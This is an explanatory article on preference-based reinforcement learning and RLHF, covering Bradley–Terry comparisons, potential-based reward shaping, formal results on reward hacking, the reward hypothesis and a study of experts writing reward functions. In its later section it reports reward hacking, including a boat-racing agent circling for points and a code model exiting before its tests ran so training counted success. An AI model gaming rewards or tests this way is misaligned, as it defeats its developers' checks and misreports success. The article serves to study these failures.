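# Asking people for preferences instead of reward values

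## Rewards, comparisons and the case for asking people to compare

Preference-based reinforcement learning methods train AI systems on people's judgements of which of two behaviours is better. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a number, the reward, for every step a system takes, and somebody has to choose those numbers. Preference-based methods infer them from the judgements. Engineers use these methods to train robots and large language models, the systems behind chatbots. For language models, the usual name is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

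### Three ways to tell a robot what is wanted

Consider a robot that has to clear a table after dinner. At each step it receives an observation, such as a camera image and the angles of its joints, and takes an action, such as closing its gripper. Its policy is the rule that picks the action. A reward function gives each step a number, and the total over a whole course of behaviour is the return. Designers often discount later rewards, multiplying a reward that comes *t* steps from now by γ<sup>*t*</sup> for some γ a little below 1, so that the return is

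$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots$$

Over many attempts, training shifts the policy towards actions that lead to a higher return. The reward is the robot's only information about what its owner wants.

The owner could write the reward function herself. Suppose she gives +1 for each object that leaves the table and −0.01 for each second that passes, with no discounting. A robot that carries ten dishes to the kitchen in five minutes earns 10 − 3 = 7. A robot that sweeps all ten onto the floor in five seconds earns 9.95. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting high reward from behaviour that does not serve the intended objective. The intended objective is whatever the person wants, whether or not she has written it down.

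She could instead watch the robot and score it, giving 7 out of 10 to a careful but slow attempt. Or she could watch two short stretches of behaviour (segments), one where the robot stacks the plates and one where its elbow pushes a glass towards the edge, and say which is better. For both jobs she only has to recognise good clearing when she sees it. She could also show the robot how to do the task, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) points out that people cannot easily demonstrate some behaviours, such as those of a robot with many joints and a body quite unlike a human one.

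### The Bradley–Terry formula

A comparison yields only "this one", while training needs numbers. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, which supposes that each item has a hidden value *v* and that the chance of someone preferring A to B depends on the difference between the two values:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(v_A - v_B)}}$$

If two items have equal values, the person has a 50% chance of preferring either one. If the values differ by 1, the person has a 73% chance of preferring the item with the higher value. The chance rises to 88% for a difference of 2 and 95% for a difference of 3. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, also write the model as a ratio. If each item has a positive worth π, the chance that the person prefers A to B is π<sub>A</sub>/(π<sub>A</sub> + π<sub>B</sub>), and the value *v* is the logarithm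 of the worth. Only differences in value matter, so adding 100 to every item's value doesn't change the predictions.

Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, applied the model to 372 judgements from a taste test of four versions of the same product and estimated the worth of each. Tasters preferred version 2 to version 1 in 112 of 140 trials, or 80%. The fitted worths, 0.52 for version 2 and 0.11 for version 1, imply 83%, which corresponds to a difference in value of about 1.6. Nobody compared version 3 with version 4, but both were compared with the other two versions, and their fitted worths of 0.23 and 0.14 imply that 62% of tasters would choose version 3. A statistical test gave no reason to doubt the model for these data. In Bradley's experience, the model usually fitted food and consumer tests, and when it failed, one of the items often had some characteristic that the others lacked.

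### From comparisons to a trained robot

Deep reinforcement learning can need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, so judging everything the robot does would take far too much of the owner's time. The standard solution is to train a neural network, called a reward model, on a small sample of her judgements and use its predictions for the rest. Christiano and colleagues' version works as a loop.

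1. The robot acts under its current policy, which at the start is random, and the software records the results.
2. The software picks pairs of segments, one to two seconds long in their experiments, and shows them to a labeller. The labeller chooses one, marks them as equal, or says that she cannot compare them, in which case the pair drops out of the data.
3. The reward model assigns a reward to every step in both segments. Summing these gives each segment a value, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns the difference into a predicted chance that the labeller prefers one to the other. An optimiser then adjusts the network so that the labeller's actual choices become more probable.
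4. A conventional reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy to earn more of the predicted reward. The robot's behaviour changes, the labeller sees new segments, and the loop continues.

The fitting step minimises a quantity called the cross-entropy loss. For pairs with a clear winner it is

$$\text{loss} = -\sum \log P(\text{chosen segment} \succ \text{other segment})$$

Suppose the reward model gives the plate-stacking clip a total of 1.5 and the glass-pushing clip a total of 0.5. It therefore predicts a 73% chance that the labeller will prefer stacking. If she chooses stacking, this pair adds 0.31 to the loss. If she chooses the other clip, it adds 1.31, and training changes the rewards more. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that labellers answer at random 10% of the time, because people make mistakes even when one clip is obviously better. This assumption keeps every predicted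 probability between 5% and 95%.

Scores can be used in almost the same way, with the reward model learning to predict each segment's score and policy training left unchanged. A fair test of comparisons against scores can therefore hold nearly everything else fixed. Comparisons can also be used without a reward model. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) describes methods that adjust the policy directly, and others that learn to predict which of two actions a person would favour without giving either a value.

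### Where the method came from

The statistics of comparison are much older than their use in robotics. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone used people's inconsistency when judging the same pair more than once to measure how different the two items seem to them. If a handwriting specimen looks a little better or worse on each viewing, the share of comparisons it wins against another specimen shows how far apart the two lie. In the simplest version of his law, an 84% preference puts them about 1.4 units apart, where one unit is the spread in how a single specimen appears from one viewing to the next. Thurstone called the resulting scale "at best an artificial construct". He used a normal curve where Bradley and Terry used a logistic one, but according to Hamilton and colleagues the two fitted models are usually very similar.

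The mathematician Ernst Zermelo developed the logistic version by the end of the 1920s to rate chess players. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Bradley came to the problem through tests of taste and smell, where there is no natural measuring scale and tasters tire quickly when given many samples at once.

Reinforcement learning researchers took up the idea around 2011, when two papers appeared at the same machine learning conference. *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, by Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, dealt with swarms of small robots. An expert can hardly demonstrate the part of one robot in a swarm, and usually does not know what each robot should do, but she can tell when the group does better. In their method, the robot demonstrated a policy, the expert ranked it against earlier ones, and the software used the ranking to estimate returns and propose another policy.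 They aimed to need only a few dozen to a couple of hundred rankings. *Preference-Based Policy Iteration*, by Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues (2011), aimed to widen the kinds of feedback an agent could learn from.

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues brought the approach to deep learning. Earlier experiments by Akrour's group had used small problems and hand-coded features. The new system handled Atari games and simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom, with human feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions. Developers later applied the approach to language models, where the labeller reads two responses and picks the better one. Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, list safety, factual accuracy and aesthetic quality among the hard-to-formulate aims that developers have pursued this way.

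### Six claims in the case for comparisons

Papers that use comparisons tend to justify them in a sentence or two near the beginning. Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Learning with Trees*, are fuller than most, and even they need only a short paragraph. Unpacked, the case contains at least six claims:

- Reward functions are hard to write correctly.
- The numbers in a reward function are hard to interpret.
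- Comparing is quicker and less noisy than scoring.
- Comparing avoids problems of calibration, meaning agreement between labellers, or within one labeller over time, about what a given score stands for.
- Comparisons carry enough information to train on.
- People's comparisons follow their intended objective.

One of these claims can hold while another fails. For example, a labeller who always picks the clip in which the robot moves faster will be quick and perfectly consistent, but she will train a robot that hurries and drops things. Reward functions could also be very hard to write, yet asking people for scores could solve that problem better than asking for comparisons.

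Wirth and colleagues give four reasons why rewards are hard to write. The first is reward hacking, as when a vacuum cleaner covers up dirt so that its camera no longer detects any. Second, a reward often has to guide the learner as well as define the goal, and it is hard to balance the two. Third, some outcomes, such as a patient's death in a system that plans cancer treatment, seem to call for an infinite penalty, but the standard algorithms don't work with infinite rewards, so the designer has to pick a finite number. Fourth, when a task has several aims, the designer has to specify how much each is worth relative to the others, and she may not know.

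The last two reasons also concern what the numbers mean. Suppose the owner of the table-clearing robot adds a penalty of −5 for each breakage. With +1 for each object removed, and leaving time aside, the robot gains on average by moving a glass only if the risk of breaking it is below one in five, so it will leave riskier glasses where they are. The owner may never have thought about what risk of breakage she would accept. Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2012) observe in *Preference-based reinforcement learning* that in many real domains numerical feedback is either not readily available or invented arbitrarily to suit the algorithm. All of this supports having people judge behaviour, but it does not yet favour comparing over scoring.

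Bewley and colleagues cite psychology experiments in which people found relative judgements easier than absolute ones and made them more consistently. Christiano and colleagues also say they found consistent comparisons much easier to obtain than consistent scores, but they offer this as motivation and give no figures. Labellers watch two clips to make a single choice between them, but only one clip to give a score out of ten, so whichever method is quicker per answer may not be quicker per unit of information. Kompatscher and colleagues complain about needing more than 700 comparisons to teach a simulated robot something as simple as walking forward, and about labellers having no say in which pairs they see.

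The calibration argument for comparisons is that a scorer has to keep a scale in her head, and the scale drifts. Thurstone observed that someone who looks at two handwriting specimens in a generous mood will think better of both, so the difference between them stays about the same. The mood would, however, raise the score she gave each one. He also described an opposite effect, in which an unusually fine specimen makes the one beside it look worse, so the two seem further apart than they are. This effect comes from putting the specimens side by side, and someone who scores them on separate days may avoid it.

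Researchers disagree more about whether comparisons carry enough information. Cao, Wong and Lin (2020), in *Weak Human Preference Supervision For Deep Reinforcement Learning*, object that a plain choice does not show how much better the chosen segment is, and propose that labellers rate the strength of their preference between 0 and 1. Their simulated robots earned more reward when trained on these strengths. However, the strengths came from a program with access to the true reward, so it remains open whether people could supply them. Wirth and colleagues raise the same doubt about ratings in general. They note that a rating contains more information than a choice, but that it is unclear whether an expert can convey the extra information reliably. The Bradley–Terry model can instead be used to estimate strength from how often people disagree about a pair, and estimation theory gives the conditions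 under which this works.

The claim about the intended objective is the easiest to overlook, because the formula assumes it. In step 3 of the training loop, the value behind a labeller's choice is the sum of rewards within the segment. The owner might see one clip in which the table is nearly bare and the robot stands still, and another in which the table is crowded and the robot removes two plates. If removing a plate earns the reward, the second clip has the higher total, but a person could reasonably prefer the first because the table looks cleaner. Wirth and colleagues noted that when two courses of behaviour start from different situations, a preference may reflect the situation or the policy, and they knew of no algorithm that could handle this in practice. Christiano and colleagues generally did compare segments that started from different situations, and they reported that their method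 still learned most of its tasks. That success is indirect evidence about the labellers, because a robot can learn to do the task well even if many individual choices followed something other than the reward.

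## Theory of why a reward function is hard to write and to read

An agent trained by reinforcement learning maximises its return, so a reward at one step matters only through its effect on the total. Nobody can interpret a reward of 7 without seeing the rest of the reward function. If every reward were ten times larger, the best behaviour would stay the same. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) compares rewards to the words and grammar of a language. On this account, rewards get their meaning only from the preferences they represent, which rank some behaviours above others. To work out that ranking, a reader needs the whole reward function, the discount and some knowledge of how the environment responds.

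### A reward that pays for going back and forth

Suppose a robot starts three steps from its goal. It earns 1 for each step nearer, 0 for a step away and 10 for reaching the goal, which ends the episode. Each number looks sensible, and going straight to the goal earns 1 + 1 + 1 + 10 = 13. But stepping nearer and back again for 100 steps earns 50, and the robot can still collect the 13 afterwards.

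Discounting can change the winner. At 0.9 per step, the direct route earns

$$1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 \times (1 + 10) \approx 10.8$$

while stepping back and forth forever earns

$$1 + 0.9^2 + 0.9^4 + \cdots = \frac{1}{1 - 0.9^2} \approx 5.3$$

At a discount of 0.99, the loop is worth more, about 50 compared with 12.8. The better choice changes at a discount of roughly 0.96, so the same reward function can lead to two quite different behaviours depending on the discount, which may not be stated beside it.

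Engineers often choose a discount factor to make training more stable. Knox's *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* distinguishes the discount factor that is part of the problem from the one used by the learning algorithm. Lowering the algorithm's factor makes training more stable, and deep reinforcement learning papers usually keep it at 0.99 or below. For a car that makes ten decisions a second, a factor of 0.99 shrinks a reward to a tenth of its value in about 23 seconds. An engineer who only wants to stabilize training can therefore change what the car learns to do.

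Adding the same amount to every reward can also reverse the optimal behaviour. A robot that loses 1 per step until it reaches the goal does best to hurry. Adding 2 to each reward makes it gain 1 per step, so it does best to stay away from the goal. As Knox notes, such a shift is harmless if all courses of behaviour from a given state have the same length, but their lengths vary in tasks that end at a goal.

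### Additions that leave the best behaviour unchanged

The back-and-forth robot gains 1 on the way in and loses nothing on the way out. Subtracting 1 for each step away cancels the gain.

| Discount | Straight to the goal | Back and forth | Back and forth, with the charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (100 steps) | 13 | 50 | 0 |
| 0.9 (forever) | 10.8 | 5.3 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 (forever) | 12.8 | 50.3 | 0.5 |

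Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the general rule behind this repair. Give every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, and add the following to the reward for moving from *s* to *s*′:

$$F(s, s') = \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Whatever potentials the designer picks, the optimal policies stay the same. To see why, add up the discounted extras over *T* steps. Each potential along the way appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, which leaves only the ends:

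$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Without discounting, a robot that travels in a loop earns nothing extra, because it ends where it began. With discounting, the first term fades over a long run, and what remains depends only on where the robot started. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) shows that the addition lowers the value of every policy from state *s* by exactly Φ(*s*), so near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal.

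In the example, the potential is minus the distance to the goal. Without discounting, the formula gives +1 for a step nearer and −1 for a step away, which is the repair above. Every route that reaches the goal then earns 13, so the robot gains nothing by looping or by hurrying. With a discount of 0.9, the formula gives 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0 for the three steps in, and −0.7 for stepping back to the start. The discounted total of these extras is 3.0 both for a robot that goes straight to the goal and for one that shuttles forever, so their rewards differ only by the 10 for arriving.

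Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Unless the designer knows more about the environment, any addition of another form may make a worse policy optimal. Among other conditions, the theorem assumes that every policy eventually ends the episode if there is no discount. According to *Reward Shaping*, a set of lecture notes, the operations researcher Evan Porteus published a version of the main result in 1975.

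The theorem shows that reward numbers can mislead a reader. Suppose one designer gives a reward of 10 for reaching the goal and nothing else, with a discount of 0.9. Another designer starts from that function and adds a potential of 100 on the cell two steps from the goal and 0 everywhere else. The robot now gains 90 for entering that cell and loses 100 for leaving it in either direction. Going straight to the goal still earns 90 − 0.9 × 100 + 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. A robot that enters the cell and stays there loses 10 at every further step, so its return is 0. But most readers of the second function would conclude that the designer wants the robot in that cell. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the theorem to the full set of changes that preserve the optimal policies.

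But some reward functions are easy to read. If the robot loses 1 per step until it reaches the goal, its return is minus the time taken. If a chess program gets 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, its expected return is its chance of winning. Knox recommends designing reward functions with returns like these, which people can check against what they want.

### Sparse and dense rewards

A reward function that gives 10 at the goal and 0 everywhere else is easy to read and defines the task well. It is hard to learn from, though, because it supplies almost none of what *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) calls the "bread crumbs" that lead a learner to a solution.

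A robot that starts against the far wall of a corridor and moves at random takes 9 steps on average to reach a goal three steps away, but 10,000 steps to reach one 100 steps away. Until it first reaches the goal, its rewards give it no reason to prefer either direction. Researchers call such a reward sparse. Adding a penalty of 1 per step gives every move a reward value but provides little more guidance, because the penalty is the same in both directions.

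Dense rewards, such as rewards for steps towards the goal, give informative feedback along the way. To write them, the designer has to say something about how to do the task, and she may be wrong. Knox considers a reward of 0 for each action towards the goal and −1 for any other action. Maximising this reward minimises the number of wrong moves, provided the designer knows which moves are wrong and the goal doesn't change. Knox advises designers to "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them". But a learner that gets feedback only on outcomes may never come across a good one.

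Potential-based additions look like a way to have both. The designer writes a sparse reward for what she wants and uses a potential for hints, and bad hints cannot change which policy is best. The ideal potential would be the optimal value of each state, but a designer who knew those values would already have solved the task, so she has to use a rough guess. For example, in one grid world where a move succeeds 80% of the time, Ng and colleagues estimated each state's value as minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8.

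According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, which tests these rewards on a simulated running humanoid, most successes in robotics used dense rewards that are simpler than potential-based ones and carry no guarantee. Earlier studies of potential-based rewards mostly dealt with grid worlds and other small systems. Roy (2024) surveys a wide range of methods in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* and concludes that there is no universal solution.

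Learning the reward from comparisons does not remove the problem. A reward model is also a dense reward, and the usual fitting procedure does not restrict its errors to the harmless potential-based form.

### When a proxy cannot be hacked

A designer who cannot write down everything she wants might settle for a simpler reward that at least never points the wrong way. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, investigated when such a reward exists. They call the reward used in training the proxy, and the one that captures the designer's wishes the true reward. Write *J* for a policy's expected return. The pair is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

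$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) < J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

If no such policies exist, the pair is unhackable, and raising the proxy return can never lower the true return.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. Suppose first that the robot picks a fixed set of rooms. The owner can then safely leave the kitchen out of the reward, because no set of rooms scores higher than another on this proxy reward while being worth less to her. If she also leaves out the bedroom, the proxy gives 1 for cleaning only the attic and 0 for cleaning the other two rooms, although she would prefer to have those two cleaned.

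Even the proxy that omits only the kitchen fails once the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans just the attic, and only on half of all days, averages 0.5 on both the proxy and the true reward. One that cleans just the kitchen, but does so every day, gets 0 on the proxy and a true return of 1, so the proxy ranks the two robots in the wrong order.

Skalse and colleagues proved that when the robot may use any policy, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards rates all policies as equal. The argument is short for a robot that may toss a coin at the start and then stick to one plan. Suppose the two rewards never disagree. Then some policy is best under both and some policy is worst under both. By tossing a weighted coin to choose between these two, the robot can reach every return in between.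 Any other policy therefore matches the return from some coin weight on the true reward and from some coin weight on the proxy. If these weights differed, a coin weighted halfway between them would beat the policy on one reward and lose to it on the other, contradicting the assumption. The weights must therefore be equal for every policy, so the two rewards rank all policies identically.

For any finite list of policies with at least two that behave differently, there is a proxy that is unhackable without being equivalent to the true reward. Restricting attention instead to policies that do nearly as well as possible on the proxy, or to policies that are almost free of randomness, doesn't help.

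The definition is very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. A single misranked pair makes a proxy hackable, even if the difference is tiny and training is unlikely to produce the pair. A proxy can also count as hackable because it overlooks good behaviour. A robot learning to wash dishes could in principle solve climate change instead, but its designer need not worry that the proxy leaves this out. A hackable proxy therefore will not necessarily be hacked. The theorem also applies to reward models fitted to human judgements, which Skalse and colleagues call "almost certainly hackable", so it gives no reason to prefer comparisons to handwritten rewards.

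*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw et al., 2024) proposed a definition of hacking closer to the failures people worry about. The proxy must correlate with the true reward on the situations and actions that a base policy produces, and hacking occurs if the policy that maximises the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. The back-and-forth robot is hacking by this definition. When it wanders at random, its payments correlate fairly well with reaching the goal, since the largest one comes there. But a robot that maximises the payments at a discount of 0.99 never reaches the goal, which is worse than wandering. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) shows that this weaker standard can be met, by proving that the proxies its method repairs are not hackable in this sense.

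### Whether every goal fits a single number

All of this assumes that a true reward exists. In 2004 the computer scientist Richard Sutton stated this assumption as the reward hypothesis, that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. If the hypothesis is false, even the most skilled person could not write a reward for some goals.

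Abel and colleagues showed that such goals exist for the usual kind of reward, called Markov, which depends only on the current situation and action. One of their examples works like this. Suppose the owner of the table-clearing robot wants the glasses in one cupboard and the plates in the other, and does not mind which is which. The robot earns *g*<sub>L</sub> or *g*<sub>R</sub> for putting the glasses in the left or right cupboard, and *p*<sub>L</sub> or *p*<sub>R</sub> for the plates. The two tidy arrangements must both beat the two mixed ones. But

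$$(g_L + p_R) + (g_R + p_L) = (g_L + p_L) + (g_R + p_R)$$

so the tidy arrangements cannot both come out ahead. The difficulty disappears if the robot's description of the situation records where the glasses went, because the reward for the plates can then depend on it.

To find out how common such goals are, they drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no matching reward function. They also wrote an algorithm that finds a matching reward function whenever one exists and reports when none does. But the algorithm needs a full model of the environment and a list of the acceptable policies, and a designer who has both has little need for reinforcement learning.

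Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, then worked out exactly which goals qualify. They treat a goal as a set of preferences over courses of behaviour, including gambles between them, and prove that a Markov reward can represent it if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms:

- Completeness: the person can rank any two options, with ties allowed.
- Transitivity: if she ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, she ranks A at least as high as C.
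- Independence: mixing both options with the same third option, at the same odds, never changes their ranking.
- Continuity: for any good, middling and bad option, some gamble between the good and the bad is exactly as attractive as the middling one.
- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step in front of two courses of behaviour multiplies the gap in value between them by a factor from 0 to 1, which may depend on the step.

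The first four axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice. They guarantee that some reward function exists, but its rewards may depend on everything that has happened so far. The fifth makes a Markov reward possible. The cupboard goal violates the fifth axiom, because which of the two places is better for the plates depends on where the glasses went.

Independence is more contentious. Suppose the owner wants as many dishes cleared as possible, provided the robot breaks no more than half a dish per evening on average. A fast robot clears ten dishes and breaks one, while a careful robot clears six and breaks none, so she prefers the careful one. Now suppose a coin flip decides each evening whether the robot works at all. The fast robot then averages five dishes cleared and half a dish broken, which is within her limit, while the careful one averages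 three cleared, so she now prefers the fast one.

Bowling and colleagues conclude that goals with this kind of limit do not always fit their notion of a goal. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) argues instead that the drives of living things often take the form of minimum requirements like this one, so no single reward maximised in expectation can represent them. The theorem does not settle which view is right, because that depends on whether a reasonable person may violate independence.

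Other critics reject different axioms. Completeness fails when people cannot rank two goods against each other, and *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a single number cannot represent such goods. Continuity fails for anyone who would not accept any risk of a patient's death, however small, in exchange for a more comfortable treatment. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) offers axioms for goals of this kind, in which one objective takes strict priority over another.

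Richer formats can express more, but no format is best at everything. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, proved that rewards made of several numbers can pick out any set of policies that involve no randomness. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that Markov rewards and temporal logic, a language for stating what must eventually or always happen, can each express preferences that the other cannot. For example, temporal logic can express a preference of the cupboard type that Markov rewards cannot.

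Someone writing a reward can easily fix the cupboard problem with a little extra memory. Strict limits and goods that cannot be ranked are harder to handle, and asking for comparisons does not avoid these difficulties if the software then fits an ordinary reward model to the answers.

### A written reward as evidence

A reward function that works in one environment can fail in another. Abel and colleagues proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments even though no single reward works in all of them. In practice, a designer writes the reward with certain situations in mind, and the robot later encounters others.

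Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, suggest that the robot should take the written function as evidence of what the designer wants instead of as its definition. They assume that she probably chose a function that leads to good behaviour in the environment she was designing for. If *r*\* is the reward she has in mind, r̃ is the one she wrote and M̃ is the training environment, then

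$$P(\tilde r \mid r^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\big(\beta \, \mathbb{E}[\, r^*(\xi) \mid \tilde r, \tilde M \,]\big)$$

Here ξ is the robot's course of behaviour in training when it pursues r̃, and β measures how good a designer she is. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, turns this into a probability for each possible *r*\*.

Suppose the owner of the table-clearing robot tries it with plastic dishes, then writes the reward function "+1 for each object removed". She may not mind breakages, or she may mind them a great deal. Both possibilities lead to the same behaviour with plastic dishes, so her function is no evidence for either, and the robot should not change the probability it assigns to each. If it later has to clear a wine glass, it will sweep the glass off the table if it takes the function literally, but handle it with care if it considers both possibilities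 and plans for the worse one.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea in a grid world where the designer wants the robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. The training map has no lava, but the test map does. A robot that takes the written reward function literally drives straight through the lava. A robot that infers the designer's wishes treats the written function as uninformative about the value of lava, and goes round it. In a harder version, the designer never defines "lava" as a category, and the robot has to detect from its raw observations that something is unfamiliar.

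The inference takes a lot of computation because the robot has to work out the behaviour that would result from every reward function the designer could have written. One shortcut treats the written function as a set of demonstrations in the training environment, where β sets the number of demonstrations. The method also requires knowing which environment the designer had in mind. The robot is cautious because it plans for bad possibilities, so it could take needless detours if it meets many unfamiliar but harmless things.

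In this framework, a written reward and an answer to "which of these two is better?" are both observations of what a person wants, and each needs its own model of how people produce it. The model for written rewards depends heavily on β, whose value is assumed. Estimating it would require watching people design rewards and measuring how often they get them wrong.

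## Studies of people and language models writing reward functions

Researchers have watched only a few dozen people design reward functions, mostly for small problems. Individual failures are much better known. *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016) describes an agent that OpenAI trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players get points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, crashing into other boats and catching fire, instead of finishing the race. It still scored about 20% more on average than human players.

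*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that OpenAI trained to write code, with automatic tests supplying the reward. The model found a bug that let its program exit before all the tests had run, and the training software counted this as a success.

Cases like these prove that rewards can fail but don't show how often they do, because hardly anyone writes a report about a reward function that worked. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) came closer to measuring this with an audit in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*. They applied eight simple checks to reward functions from published papers on self-driving cars, wherever a paper gave enough detail, and found flaws in nearly all of them. One check compares the reward function's ranking of several drives with a person's, and another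 calculates the crash risk that would be acceptable under the reward function. A third flags any reward that the designers arrived at by trial and error, which is a warning sign but doesn't prove the reward wrong. According to *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023), every paper in the audit reported using trial and error.

Booth and colleagues also surveyed 24 practitioners at two large companies and two US universities, all of whom had designed a reward function in the past year. In their most recent projects, 7 had seen the agent exploit a loophole in the reward, and 13 had changed the reward because the agent stopped improving too early. Only 4 had seen no poor behaviour after training. Since designers can only report the loopholes they noticed, 7 is probably an undercount.

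### Thirty experts and four numbers

Booth and colleagues wanted to measure failure directly, so they chose a task with a known right answer. The task, Hungry Thirsty, is a grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent has 200 steps and should spend as many of them as possible not hungry. It can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty, and eating relieves its hunger for one step. After it drinks, it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again on each step.

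The designer picks four numbers, one for each state of the agent's body: hungry and thirsty, hungry only, thirsty only, or neither. Writing the goal down directly gives [0, 0, 1, 1], or one point for every step without hunger.

In a set of computational experiments, they tested whether a reward function that works well with one learning set-up also works well with another. They trained ten agents on each of 5,196 reward functions and ranked the functions by how long the agents went without hunger over all of training. Then they changed one setting and ranked the functions again. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, near 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. Tau was only 0.07 when they changed the discount from 0.99 to 0.8, and 0.11 when they changed the learning rate, which sets how strongly each new experience shifts the agent's estimates.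 They also tried four different algorithms on 107 reward functions that experts had written in the human part of the study, and tau ranged from −0.08 to 0.25.

With the reward function [−1, −1, −1, 0.1], for example, agents spent about 94,000 of a possible 400,000 steps without hunger when the discount factor was 0.8, but about 13,000 when it was 0.99. Booth and colleagues call this overfitting, by analogy with a statistical model that fits its own data well and other data poorly.

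Part of the discount result has little to do with learning, because a different discount can make a different behaviour optimal under the same rewards. The learning-rate result avoids this problem, since the learning rate doesn't change which behaviour is optimal. Some reward functions also did much better across settings than the low correlations suggest. The best one at a discount of 0.99 was [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5], which is the plain goal, [0, 0, 1, 1], multiplied by 0.55 with 0.05 then subtracted. Over 1,000 further runs, it did at least as well at discounts of 0.8 and 0.5 as the functions that had come top there. At a higher learning rate, though, it did clearly worse than the function that had come top at that rate.

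The human part of the study had 30 participants from four US research universities. Most were PhD students, and all had some training or research experience in reinforcement learning. Each had an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings. The first 12 worked on a 6 × 6 grid and struggled, so the researchers gave the other 18 a 4 × 4 grid.

The researchers checked each reward function by computing the best behaviour under it, which removes the luck of training, and comparing the time without hunger with what [0, 0, 1, 1] achieves. Of the 30 reward functions, 25 passed when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 passed when they were in opposite corners. The reward functions of the other 16 experts (53%) failed to encode the task.

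Every participant could have succeeded, because all the available algorithms could learn from [0, 0, 1, 1] and the instructions stated that the aim was to eat as much as possible. But 97% of participants added hints of their own.

Most of the failures occurred because the expert set the rewards by judging how good each state was compared with the others, which happened in 83% of sessions. One participant reasoned that it is best to be neither hungry nor thirsty, worst to be both, and better to be hungry than thirsty, and wrote [−1, 0.3, −0.35, 1]. These numbers are sensible as judgements of the four states.

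Now suppose the food is nine steps from the water, the longest distance on the small grid. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking earns 0.3 on nearly every step. While eating it earns 1, which is 0.7 more. But each step at the food carries a 10% chance of thirst, and a thirsty agent has to walk nine steps back at −1 each, or 1.3 less per step than if it had stayed. The expected cost is

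$$0.1 \times 9 \times 1.3 = 1.17$$

for each step of eating. This is more than the 0.7 it gains, so the agent does best to stand at the water and drink until time runs out.

Only 30% of the experts mentioned that rewards add up over time, and recognizing this didn't always prevent mistakes. One said that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty "is not the way to go", because the agent would collect it at the water instead of looking for food. The same participant submitted [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1], which has this flaw and fails when food and water are far apart.

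These experts knew what they wanted and could rank the states, but they made mistakes when they turned the ranking into rewards. If someone had shown them an agent that eats and an agent that stands at the water for 200 steps, they would surely have picked the one that eats. This is good evidence for asking people to judge behaviour instead of writing rewards, though the experts could have separated the two agents just as well by giving each a score.

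Booth and colleagues also report that 68% of experts overfit their reward function to an algorithm or its settings. This figure is less reliable than the 53%. It represents 15 of the 22 experts who tried several reward functions and whose final one passed in the easy layout. An expert counted as overfitting if any of her earlier attempts beat her final choice by a set margin with any one of three standard algorithms. The margin equals 4 more steps without hunger per 200-step episode. The test leaves out the algorithm the expert had used.

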